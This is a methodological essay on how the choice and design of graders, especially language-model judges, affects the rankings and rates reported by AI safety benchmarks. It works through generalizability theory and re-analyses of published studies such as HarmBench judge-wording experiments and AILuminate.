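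MA-Bench is an example of a nearly constant difference in strictness. The Claude Opus 5 judge scored every model 6 to 12 points higher than the main judge, GPT-5.6, did, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro judge scored them 1 to 8 points higher. The strong models stayed above the weak ones, but the increases were uneven enough to change the order of neighbours. The GPT-5.6 judge put Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 3.5 points. The Gemini judge scored Opus 2.6 points higher and Astra 6.5 points higher, which put Astra ahead by 0.4. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues do not treat adjacent models as separated anyway, because the confidence intervals on their main results extend about 8 points either side.

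The K-Bench judges differed even more in strictness. The strictest, gpt-5.6-sol, called 22% of the results fully successful, and the most lenient, qwen3.8-max, called 49% successful. The three judges' rankings were nearly identical except at the top, where gpt-5.6-sol put itself first and the other two put claude-opus-5 first. The average over all three judges has gpt-5.6-sol ahead by 0.42 points out of 10, but only because gpt-5.6-sol gave claude-opus-5 a score of 6.40, while the other judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. So a W of 0.955 can still leave first place unresolved, and first place is often the result that people quote.

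### Errors that graders share

Graders who make the same mistakes can agree with each other and still get the order wrong. Suppose that 10% of A's responses and 16% of B's are truly harmful, but B writes its harmful responses in technical language and two graders miss the same half of them. If they make no other errors, both report 10% for A and 8% for B. Their kappa is 1 and their rankings match, but both wrongly rank A as more harmful than B. A third grader who missed the same responses would make this ranking look even more secure.

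Language-model judges can come to share a blind spot in several ways. In MA-Bench, for example, all three judges used the same prompt and requirements, so a badly worded requirement would affect all of them. Brueckner and colleagues' warning that a panel can be "reliably wrong" about the level of the scores also applies to their order.

The search studies compared rankings from language models with rankings from human verdicts, but the rank correlations in the four recent benchmarks only compare rankings from language models with each other. Checking the order would require human verdicts on enough responses from every model to rank the models without the judge, and none of the four benchmarks has that many. For MA-Bench, four military planners checked 190 verdicts spread over ten briefs. The human check in ProactBench produced a consensus on only 7 to 11 responses for each of five models.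 Such samples can show whether a judge broadly applies the criteria as people do, but they could easily miss an error confined to one model.

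## Check which graders scored which responses

Readers can detect a grader who is harsh on one system only if they know which graders scored that system's responses. It helps to draw a grid with a row for each system and a column for each grader, then fill in the cells for which the evaluation has verdicts. Suppose the full grid for two systems would contain these attack success rates:

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
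|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | 32% |
| System B | 26% | 36% |

An evaluation has a crossed design if every grader scores every response. Here grader 2 is harsher than grader 1 by 12 points on A and by 10 points on B. The 2-point difference between those gaps is the grader-by-system interaction. It is too small to reverse the order, so both graders put B above A.

Even in a crossed design, if each grader scores each response only once, the researcher can't tell a grader's stable reaction to a response from a verdict that would change on a second try. For this reason, Anand (2026) collected three verdicts from each judge on each response in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of how finely benchmarks with language-model judges can separate systems.

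### One grader, or a different grader for each system

Many evaluations fill only one column:

| | Grader 1 |
|---|---|
| System A | 20% |
| System B | 26% |

Grader 1's general strictness matters little for the order because it applies to both systems. But the 6-point gap could be a real difference, extra harshness towards B, or a mixture, and we can't tell which from this column. Running the same grader again would only measure how consistent its verdicts are, and a grader can be consistently unfair to B.

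It is worse if each system has its own grader:

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System A | not scored | 32% |
| System B | 26% | not scored |

Now A looks more harmful by 6 points, although both graders would rate B as more harmful. Grader 2 would have given B 36%, which is 4 points higher than A's score, but grader 1, who is 10 points more lenient, scored B instead. The difference between the systems is confounded with the difference between the graders. Because a different grader scored each system, collecting more responses with the same design can't separate the two.

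Results tables can end up with this design when researchers copy a competitor's rate from an earlier paper instead of grading its responses again. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues compared results from plain requests with another team's published jailbreak results.

Confounding can also arise when a developer improves its grader between releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card published with that model in August, says that the company has refined its automated safety evaluations and updated the requests, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The card instead gives changes relative to the previous model, such as a 1.17-point rise in the measure of unsafe text responses. Subtracting a figure in an old card from one in a new card would mix the change in the model with the change in the test. A fair comparison requires running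 both models on the same requests and scoring their responses with the same grader.

If there are too many responses for every grader to score them all, dividing the work by request is much safer than dividing it by system:

| | Requests 1–50 | Requests 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| System A | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
| System B | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |

In this design, one grader scores both systems' responses to each request. A strict grader raises both systems' rates on the same requests, so the strictness largely cancels when the systems are compared. The search evaluations at TREC worked this way. But if B does unusually badly on the second half, you can't tell from the data whether the requests or the grader caused it.

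### The judges' share of the error in AILuminate

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed verdicts from three language-model judges on 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI-testing non-profit MLCommons. Each item is a request and a response to it. All three judges scored every item, which makes the design crossed.

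Messing's question was how precisely the data measure the average safe rate, which is the share of responses judged safe. With different items or judges, the average would have come out differently. The analysis divides this variance among its sources:

| Source | Share of the variance of the average safe rate |
|---|---|
| Which judges were on the panel | 43.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
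| Everything else, including the choice of items | 39.5% |

The item-by-judge interaction arises because judges are harsh on different items. These differences partly cancel over 141 items, but a judge's general strictness affects every item and does not. The shares imply that for single verdicts, the item-by-judge variance is about 50 times the variance from general strictness. The judge panel becomes the largest named source of variance only after averaging over items.

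This is a serious problem for anyone reporting the level. Even an unlimited number of items would leave 43.8% of the variance, so the standard error could not fall below 66% (√0.438) of its current value. Doubling the number of judges would halve both judge-related shares and remove about 30% of the variance. The usual standard error ignores the judges, and in Messing's applications to safety and political ideology it was 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected one.

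However, the 43.8% does not by itself threaten a ranking, because a judge's general strictness shifts all the systems' scores together. It could affect the ranking only if different panels scored different systems, because differences in strictness would not cancel out.

The 16.7% is harder to interpret. If the items include responses from several systems, this share includes both judges' harshness toward particular systems and their harshness toward scattered responses from all systems. Only the first can change the ranking in the long run. Messing's model has no separate term for the interaction between system and judge, which the paper lists as a limitation. Anand describes the same limitation by saying that Messing's analysis treats the item as the object of measurement (what the scores are meant to distinguish), whereas a ranking requires the system to be that object.

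Messing's analysis of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard did include an interaction with the system. The benchmark tests models on computer tasks, and the data covered 17 models in six harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The models' relative performance depended on the harness, and this interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published confidence intervals separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, but the intervals that allowed for the interaction overlapped for all 16. This is evidence about harnesses, not judges, but it shows the kind of variance that can make a ranking uncertain.

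### Reporting order and level side by side

Some studies report separate coefficients for the two kinds of agreement. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 conversations in which people sought mental health support, each with ten replies, one from a human and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four language-model judges rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, including empathy and safety. The experts did not know the source of each reply.

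The team averaged each source's scores over the conversations and then compared each judge with the human ratings using two intraclass correlations. In terms of variance, the two coefficients are

consistency = system variance / (system variance + residual variance)

absolute agreement = system variance / (system variance + grader variance + residual variance)

Grader variance comes from how strict graders are on average. The residual contains the grader-by-system interaction and random error. If a judge scores every system half a point higher than the humans do, absolute agreement falls but consistency does not change.

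For three of the attributes, the results were:

| Judge | Guidance: consistency | Guidance: agreement | Empathy: consistency | Empathy: agreement | Safety: consistency | Safety: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
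| o4-mini | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The difference is clearest for empathy. On average, the judges scored it 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the humans did, which lowered absolute agreement, but they largely preserved the differences between systems. The consistency figures are uncertain because each judge's figure is based on only nine sources of replies. Claude's 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

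For safety, by contrast, the judges' average scores were only 0.12 to 0.25 points above the human ones, but consistency was poor. This may be partly because the nine models differed little on safety. Their average human scores ranged from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance.

Consistency can be low because a judge ranks the systems differently from the humans, which is how Badawi and colleagues interpret it, or because the judge's scores have smaller gaps between systems. A judge who ranked the systems exactly as the humans did, but with gaps a quarter of the size, would have a consistency of only 0.47. Smaller gaps are plausible here, since o4-mini's average safety score was 4.97 out of 5. A rank correlation would show whether the order changed.

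The grid also has gaps because the team excluded each judge's scores for its own responses to avoid self-preference, so every judge covered a different set of nine sources. This is reasonable for comparing a judge with humans on the same replies, but it would cause problems if someone ranked the models by averaging the remaining judges' scores. On guidance, GPT-4o was the most lenient judge, scoring 0.77 points above the humans, while the other three scored 0.25 to 0.49 points above them. If each judge's leniency were the same for every model, the exclusions would lower GPT-4o's average by about 0.1 points relative to Gemini-2.0-Flash's, because the most lenient judge didn't score GPT-4o's responses. That would erase almost all of GPT-4o's 0.1-point lead in the human ratings. Comparing the two models using only the judges that scored both would avoid this.

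### Many human raters, one chatbot

Human evaluations usually have three to five raters per response, too few to study the raters themselves. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two datasets with far more. In the smaller one, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings for each conversation.

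Because the remaining raters all saw the same conversations, a rater who flagged more of them was stricter. The larger dataset has 990 conversations and 173 raters in India and the United States, but each person rated only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. A rater with a high flag rate there could be strict or could have been given worse conversations. Simple averages can't separate these two effects, though a statistical model can estimate them because the raters' conversations overlap.

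Safety experts also labeled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd majority did not, and in 4% the reverse was true. The experts' unsafe rate was therefore 26 points higher, so any estimate of that rate would depend heavily on who did the grading.

DICES can't show whether experts and crowds would rank chatbots differently, because all the conversations came from the same chatbot. Its grid has over a hundred columns but only one row. The 26-point difference might be just as large for another chatbot, or much smaller for one whose unsafe answers were easier for non-experts to recognise.

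### Reviewers who see only flagged responses

To save effort, developers often have a classifier screen all the responses and ask people to check only those it flags. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 responses from each system:

| | Flagged | Reviewer confirms as harmful | Not flagged | Harmful among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 200 | 150 | 800 | unknown |
| System B | 260 | 180 | 740 | unknown |

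If the reviewer is right, the review corrects false alarms and gives a minimum number of harmful responses for each system. It doesn't show how many harmful responses the classifier missed. If the classifier missed 80 from A and 20 from B, the totals would be 230 and 200, and A would be the more harmful system. The confirmed counts give the right order on average only if the classifier catches a similar share of harmful responses from both systems, which the review can't test. The review also can't be used to calculate kappa, because nobody knows how often the reviewer would have disagreed with the classifier about unflagged responses.

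Google DeepMind describes a review of this kind for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its staff examined flagged content and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This is useful evidence that the flags overstated the problem, but it does not show how many violations the classifier missed. The company also had specialist teams attack the model by hand, which can uncover types of harm the classifier misses but does not measure how often it misses them.

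Reviewing a random sample of unflagged responses from every system would give an estimate of how many harmful responses the classifier missed. In the example, a sample of 100 from each system would contain about ten harmful responses for A and three for B, which would strongly suggest that the classifier performs differently on the two systems. If harmful responses were much rarer among the unflagged ones, the sample would need to be larger.

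### Repeats that are only copies

Repeated verdicts from the same grader show how much of the disagreement is random. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested this on aisev, open-source evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software left its grader's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, at the provider's default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline items switched between pass and fail, with disagreement of up to about 50%.

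Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the switching, but one or two of the seven borderline items still varied, even when the settings forced the grader to choose the most probable next token each time. Seven difficult items can't be used to estimate how often ordinary verdicts change, but the remaining variation means that a single run at temperature 0 doesn't prove a grader is stable.

Technical faults can hide this variation. Anand sent judging requests through a gateway, software that relays requests to model providers. The gateway stored each reply and returned the copy when the same request arrived again. At first, 99.8% of the repeated verdicts were exact copies, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the copying because the study logged an identifier for every reply. Matching text alone would have been weak evidence, since a consistent judge may give the same short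 answer twice.

Verdicts were also missing from the grid because some judges that reason before answering used up a length limit that Anand had set for a bare score, and returned nothing. Such a judge was still listed in the reported design, although the data had no verdicts from it. In a later part of the study, one judge returned so many empty replies that Anand dropped it, and 12 of 50 requests were lost as well. Missing verdicts are especially harmful to a comparison if they are more common for one system, for example because its responses are longer. Counting the valid verdicts for each grader and system would reveal both the missing judge and any imbalance.

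### What papers disclose

Readers often can't reconstruct the grid from a published paper. Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 on evaluation with language-model judges, and drew a sample in which 227 compared systems this way. A language model then looked for specific disclosures and had to quote the evidence. The sample covers benchmarks in general, not only safety:

| Disclosure | Share of papers |
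|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of evaluation items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of the order in which the judge saw responses | 15.9% |

The table's caption gives the number of papers as 92, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of papers out of 227, not 92.

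A person recoded 30 of the papers without seeing the automated coder's answers. The person and the automated coder agreed closely on which papers repeated the judging (kappa 0.89), finding repetition in 16.7% and 20.0% of them respectively. Both figures may be too high, because they include papers that repeated the judging only to swap the order of two responses. The figure for judge versions is less certain, because the automated coder found a version in 53% of the 30 papers, while the person, who applied a looser standard, found one in 73%.

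Providers update models under the same name, so when a paper omits the judge's version, two rates from "the same judge" a few months apart may come from different graders. That would confound the comparison, and readers couldn't tell from the paper. The audit also did not record whether the same judge scored every system. Readers have to check that themselves, starting with any baseline figures that the researchers took from earlier work.

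## Separate system differences from grader effects

A crossed design lets a researcher measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the systems and how much from the graders. Generalizability theory, the method for doing this, comes from education, where examiners wanted to know how much a student's mark depended on the choice of questions and markers. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Shavelson and Webb wrote a short primer in 1991, and Brennan wrote a full textbook in 2001. Brennan's *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003) collects the main formulas.

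In a ranking of models or attacks, the object of measurement is the system, whereas in education it is usually the student. The requests and graders are facets, meaning conditions of measurement that could have been different.

### The score as a sum of effects

If every grader scores every system's response to every request, each score is a sum:

score = overall average + system + request + grader + system × request + system × grader + request × grader + residual

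Each term after the first is a deviation from what the earlier terms predict. In the first grid in the previous section, the rates from graders 1 and 2 were 20% and 32% for system A, and 26% and 36% for system B, which average 28.5%. System B is 2.5 points above that average and A is 2.5 below. Grader 2 is 5.5 points above it and grader 1 is 5.5 below. These effects predict 31.5% for grader 2 on A. The actual rate is 32%, so the interaction is half a point. The graders differ more than the systems do, but both gave B the higher rate.

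The reason is that comparing two systems means subtracting one score from the other, and any term that is the same for both systems drops out:

| Effect | Example | Can it change the order? |
|---|---|---|
| System | B produces more harmful responses than A | This is the difference to measure |
| Request | Some requests get harmful responses from every system | No |
| Grader | One grader flags more of everything | No |
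| Request × grader | One grader is strict about copyright | No |
| System × request | A is unusually weak on chemistry requests | Yes |
| System × grader | One grader is harsher on B | Yes |
| Residual | A grader misreads one response from B | Yes |

The terms marked "No" cancel only because both systems face the same requests and graders.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, explains that the residual combines random changes in a verdict with the highest-order interaction in the statistical model, unless graders score each response more than once.

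Messing's analysis of AILuminate could not provide the variances needed for a ranking, because it had no separate term for the system. Its 141 items were responses from four models to 36 requests, so the variance between items mixes differences between models with differences between requests.

### Two kinds of error, two coefficients

Each effect has a variance, which measures how widely it spreads across systems, requests or graders. Averaging over more requests or graders shrinks the error that each effect contributes. Relative error, the kind that matters for an order, contains only the effects that involve the system:

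relative error variance = (system × request variance) / requests + (system × grader variance) / graders + residual variance / (requests × graders)

The middle term does not depend on the number of requests, so collecting more of them cannot reduce it. Absolute error matters for a level, and includes the shared effects as well:

absolute error variance = relative error variance + request variance / requests + grader variance / graders + (request × grader variance) / (requests × graders)

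The two main coefficients compare these errors with the real differences between systems:

generalizability coefficient = system variance / (system variance + relative error variance)

dependability index = system variance / (system variance + absolute error variance)

Both range from 0 to 1, and the index cannot exceed the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.8, a common target, means that the typical relative error is half the typical spread between systems.

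Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) uses an invented writing test in which each student answers three essay questions and two raters mark every answer. Students correspond to systems and questions to requests. The student variance is 0.25, the student-by-question variance 0.15, the student-by-rater variance 0.04 and the residual 0.12. Relative error variance is then 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. Absolute error variance also includes differences in question difficulty and rater strictness, which add 0.03, so the dependability index is lower, at 0.68.

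These figures treat both the questions and the raters as samples from a larger set. A researcher who will only use the same three questions can treat them as fixed. Doing well on those questions then counts as being better at the test, so the student-by-question variance moves from the error to the signal, and the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88. The higher figure comes from the same data but supports a claim about only those three questions. Similarly, a coefficient for a fixed panel of judges describes how reliably that panel orders the systems, and other judges might order them differently.

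Neither coefficient tells a reader which two systems differ. For that, Anand uses the minimum detectable difference at 95% confidence:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance)

The 2 is there because both scores in a comparison contain error. Anand prefers the minimum detectable difference to the generalizability coefficient because it does not use the system variance, which is hard to estimate from a small number of systems. Even with 42 systems or more, the uncertainty in Anand's system variance was over 100% of the estimate, compared with about 7% for the minimum detectable difference.

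When each grader scores every system once, the generalizability coefficient is the consistency form of the intraclass correlation from the previous section, and the dependability index is the absolute-agreement form. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* describes the same correspondence for designs with several facets. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both forms because a consistency value above the agreement value indicates systematic bias between raters, as with the empathy scores in Badawi and colleagues' study.

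### Twelve wordings of one grading prompt

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* provides enough data for a real worked example. In this experiment, Xinran Zhang tested 12 versions of a grading prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench once, and Claude Sonnet 4-6 judged every response under every version. Half of the versions told the judge to split the response into separate claims and check each one, and the other half asked for a single overall verdict. Within each half, three versions described the judge as an experienced safety expert and three did not.

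Some of the changes in wording were tiny. Under a version that opened with "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", 21.1% of DeepSeek V3's responses counted as harmful. Under another that opened with "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level", 35.1% did.

| Model | Average over 12 wordings | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
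| DeepSeek V3 | 26.2% | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 16.0% | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 14.1% | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.5% | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Zhang reports swings and rank correlations but does not split the variance. The split below is a new calculation from the published rates for 6 models under 12 wordings, treating each wording as a separate grader.

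Each cell's predicted value is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. DeepSeek averages 26.2%, the first wording averages 6.6% over the six models, and the overall average is 12.2%, so the prediction for DeepSeek under that wording is 26.2 + 6.6 − 12.2 = 20.6%. The actual rate was 15.3%, which leaves a residual of about −5.3 points. The residual mean square is the sum of all 72 squared residuals divided by 55, the number of independent residuals in a 6-by-12 table. The mean square for models is 12 times the variance of the six model averages, and the mean square for wordings is 6 times the variance of the 12 wording averages.

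| Source | Mean square | Variance | How to get the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 938.9 | 77.1 | (938.9 − 13.3) / 12 |
| Wordings | 110.6 | 16.2 | (110.6 − 13.3) / 6 |
| Residual | 13.3 | 13.3 | |

The subtraction is needed because averages over a few wordings or models still contain some error, which would otherwise count as a real difference.

An evaluation with one wording would have a generalizability coefficient of 77.1 / (77.1 + 13.3) = 0.85 and a dependability index of 77.1 / (77.1 + 16.2 + 13.3) = 0.72. Its minimum detectable difference would be 1.96 × √(2 × 13.3), or about 10 points. By the usual standards, one wording is good enough to rank these six models as a group but less dependable for estimating how often any of them causes harm.

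With only six models, the coefficient is uncertain. The standard interval for an intraclass correlation, which assumes normally distributed effects, runs from about 0.67 to 0.97.

### How well the split describes the reversals

Zhang's average Kendall's tau of 0.89 fits the high coefficient, although the average kappa on single verdicts was only 0.62. But Zhang also found that the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet reversed in 83.6% of resamples. In each resample, Zhang drew a new set of requests from the 400, recalculated the rates, and counted a reversal if any two of the 12 wordings disagreed about the pair. Because one dissenting wording is enough, the figure tends to rise with the number of wordings tested. In the original data, GLM-5 had the higher rate under nine wordings and Sonnet under two, with one tie, so two wordings picked at random would put the pair in opposite orders 27% of the time.

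DeepSeek's rank as the least safe model is secure by either measure, but MiniMax's rank as the safest is less so. Zhang describes both extremes as stable, with reversals in at most 1% of resamples. In the same results, however, MiniMax and GPT-4.1 swap places in 51.5% of resamples, and they tie at 4.2% under one wording.

A threshold of 10 points separates 8 of the 15 pairs of models, which is too cautious for this table because 11 pairs keep the same order under all 12 wordings. For example, GLM-5 and Kimi are only 5.6 points apart on average, but GLM-5 has the higher rate under every wording.

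The threshold fails here because it is an average over very different pairs. Across the wordings, the standard deviation of the gap is 1.7 points for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax and 9.1 points for DeepSeek and MiniMax. The pooled figure, √(2 × 13.3), is 5.1. A researcher who cares about one pair should therefore calculate how much that pair's gap varies, which requires only the two models' rates under each wording.

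A change of wording moves high harmful rates further than low ones, which is why DeepSeek's rate swings by 24.2 points and GPT-4.1's by 2.1. A sum of separate model and wording effects cannot describe this pattern, and it predicts a harmful rate of −4% for MiniMax under the first wording.

A multiplicative pattern fits the table much better. Adding one term, which makes a wording's effect proportional to the model's average rate, accounts for 82% of the residual sum of squares. The term is about the size we would expect if each wording multiplied every model's rate by a common factor. A grader that misses a constant share of harmful responses would have that effect, which leaves the order of the models unchanged. Most of the interaction in this table therefore changes only the size of the gaps between models.

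Without the stretching, the residual variance falls from 13.3 to 2.4, and the minimum detectable difference falls to about 4 points at average strictness. This threshold separates 12 of the 15 pairs, leaving GLM-5 and Sonnet, Sonnet and Kimi, and GPT-4.1 and MiniMax undecided. Zhang's resamples show reversals in more than half of cases for these three pairs and only one other, GPT-4.1 and Kimi. Those two average 6 points apart but tie at 3.9% under a lenient wording that compresses all the rates. The extra term was chosen after seeing the data, so the close match with the resamples is partly to be expected, but plotting each model's rate against the average rate for each wording would show the same pattern in any table of this kind.

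The remaining interaction is also systematic. GLM-5's rate is 2.1 to 7.2 points higher than Sonnet's under all six wordings that check separate claims. Under the six that ask for an overall verdict, the two models are level on average, and both of the wordings that put Sonnet higher are in this group. The order of this pair therefore depends partly on the kind of prompt, which a variance calculation ignores because it treats the wordings as interchangeable draws from one large set. A researcher who has a reason to prefer one kind should compare the models under that kind alone, since an average over both describes a mixture of prompts that nobody plans to use.

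### Variation that the table cannot show

Sonnet judged its own responses along with those of the other five models. If it is lenient towards itself, it is probably lenient under every wording, and the calculation would count that leniency as a real difference between models. Sonnet's average is only 1.9 points below GLM-5's, so a small self-preference could produce that order. Adding more wordings would make the result more precise but would not remove any such bias.

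Zhang also ran a version with three judge models. Sonnet used four of the wordings that check separate claims, MiniMax M2 used four that ask for an overall verdict, and GLM-5 used the remaining four, which were the third version of each combination. The judge model therefore changed together with the wording. GLM-5 appeared to be much the strictest judge, with an average harmful rate of 14.2%. But Sonnet had judged the same responses with the same wordings in the main experiment, and that comparison gives a different picture:

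| Wordings | Judge in the second experiment | That judge's rate | Sonnet's rate with the same wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate claims, versions 1 and 2 | Sonnet | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Overall verdict, versions 1 and 2 | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Version 3 of all four combinations | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

GLM-5 is about 3 points more lenient than Sonnet, and so is MiniMax. GLM-5 looked strict only because it had the strictest wordings.

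The average tau between configurations fell from 0.89 with one judge to 0.74 with three, and the average kappa fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Since both experiments used the same responses and wordings, the fall suggests that changing the judge model affects the order in ways that changing the wording alone does not. The largest swings were similar, at 24.2 points with one judge and 25.0 with three, but the second figure reflects changes in wording as well as in judge. It therefore cannot support Zhang's conclusion that wording matters about as much as the choice of judge. Separating the two effects would require running every judge model with every wording. All three judges were also among the six models under test, so the second experiment does not remove the concern about self-preference.

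Sonnet failed to return a usable verdict in 4.6% of cases, and Zhang excluded those cases. In a check on whether the exclusion mattered, GLM-5 had a swing of 6.4 points, compared with 18.6 in the main results. The check seems to use the three-judge data, so it provides little evidence about the rates analysed here.

Each cell in the table is an average over all the requests, so the table doesn't show how results vary between requests. Part of the error from sampling requests is in the residual, but most of it is probably in the model variance, since the same responses were graded under all 12 wordings. If a model happened to do badly on these 400 requests, its rate would be too high under every wording. Someone who only wants to compare the models on HarmBench can treat the requests as fixed and ignore this error, but it does affect claims about harmful requests in general. The effect is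 modest here. With 400 requests, sampling adds at most about 2.5 to the error variance of an average model. In the worst case, the generalizability coefficient would fall from 0.85 to 0.83 and the minimum detectable difference would rise from 10 points to 11. Sampling error matters more when two models have similar rates. If GLM-5's and Sonnet's results on the same request were unrelated, sampling alone would give their gap a standard error of about 2.5 points, more than the gap itself.

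Copyright requests account for more than three quarters of the wording effect. The average rate for all six models ranges from 5.7% under one wording to 17.6% under another, a difference of 11.9 points. A quarter of the requests concern copyright, where the rate varied by 39.6 points. It varied by no more than 5.4 points in any other category, and the other six categories together could contribute at most 2.7 of the 11.9 points. The difference between wordings is therefore mainly a disagreement about what counts as a copyright violation, rather than a difference in general strictness. A clearer criterion would probably do more to resolve it than averaging over more wordings.

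### Coefficients that depend on what is scored

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, warns that a reliability coefficient can look like a property of the judge when it mostly reflects the material being graded. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten points, and chose which points each answer would contain, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the individual points.

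Zhu first tested KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist order the answers. It was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have produced almost the same value, so 0.52 isn't evidence of a mediocre judge. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as Zhu made the answers differ more in quality. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% and the answers also became more varied, KR-20 barely changed, going from 0.45 to 0.46.

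The generalizability coefficient has the same property, because system variance is in both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Zhang's data show how much the choice of models matters:

| | All six models | GLM-5, Sonnet and Kimi only |
|---|---|---|
| System variance | 77.1 | 7.8 |
| Wording variance | 16.2 | 29.5 |
| Residual variance | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.85 | 0.74 |
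| Dependability index | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Minimum detectable difference | 10 points | 5 points |

The error that can change the order is much smaller for the three middle models, but their coefficient is lower because the models are closer together. Including an extremely unsafe model as a baseline would raise the coefficient without improving the grader. The dependability index of 0.20 is a more useful warning. Changing the wording shifts these three models' rates much more than the models differ from one another, so rates from different wordings cannot be compared.

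Zhu's second case is a version of the dependability index for pass-or-fail decisions. It adds the squared distance between the average score and the pass mark to the system variance. The index can easily be mistaken for the probability of a correct decision. At four pass marks, the judge made the right decision on 90% to 96% of the answers, while the index was between 0.52 and 0.74. When calculated from the correct verdicts, where every decision is right by definition, the index was only 0.54 to 0.68. The index can also be misleadingly high. If a regulator set a limit of 50% for the six models in Zhang's data, the index would be about 0.98, simply because the limit is so far above the average rate of 12%.

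The third is Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates how often a pass or fail would match the result on an unlimited supply of similar checklist points. Even the correct verdicts scored only 0.75 to 0.85. The measure is a reasonable way to assess the checklist, but it does not show how often the judge is right about the points actually on it.

When one judge with one prompt grades every answer, the data contain no variation between graders, so no statistic calculated from the verdicts alone can separate the judge's errors from the features of the answers. Separating them requires correct labels or several versions of the grader. This argument does not depend on the figures from Zhu's experiment, which used one judge and artificial answers. Counting the 30 unusable outputs as wrong would lower that judge's accuracy at a pass mark of five points from 93% to 80%.

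A judge that always gives the same verdict when a prompt is repeated would appear perfectly reliable in a test that uses only that prompt, even if a slightly different wording would change its scores. Zhu simulated such a judge with three wordings of the prompt, and the dependability index averaged 0.87 instead of 1. But the middle 90% of simulated studies gave values from 0.67 to 0.99, because three wordings are too few to show how much scores vary across wordings in general.

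Having too few systems causes the same difficulty. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies generalizability theory with models as the object of measurement, across several safety benchmarks and scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model and structures its work). The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Dropping a benchmark on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised the estimate to 0.58, and using the data from before any exclusions lowered it to 0. The largest source of random variance, at 59%, was the interaction between model and benchmark, so a model that did well on one kind of safety test often did relatively badly on another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* concludes that the data do not support using a single combined safety score in deployment decisions. The interval is also too wide to show that such a score would be useless.

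A high generalizability coefficient can also come from a mistake that all the graders share. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates this with simulated scores for 120 requests written by English learners. Three simulated language models scored each request with four versions of a prompt. Kishore gave the models a preference for longer texts that the simulated human raters did not have. The average over all prompts and models had a coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human average. Neither figure revealed the bias. Because every model rewarded length, the extra points for long texts counted as real differences between learners, which made the scores look more reliable. Kishore found the bias only by checking whether the gap between model and human scores grew with text length.

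## Test whether the grader treats the compared systems alike

Splitting the variance cannot reveal a bias that all the graders share, so an evaluator also needs evidence about the grader's mistakes on each system. The ranking can still be right when the error rates differ, as long as the difference is too small to outweigh the true gap between the systems.

### When unequal errors reverse the order

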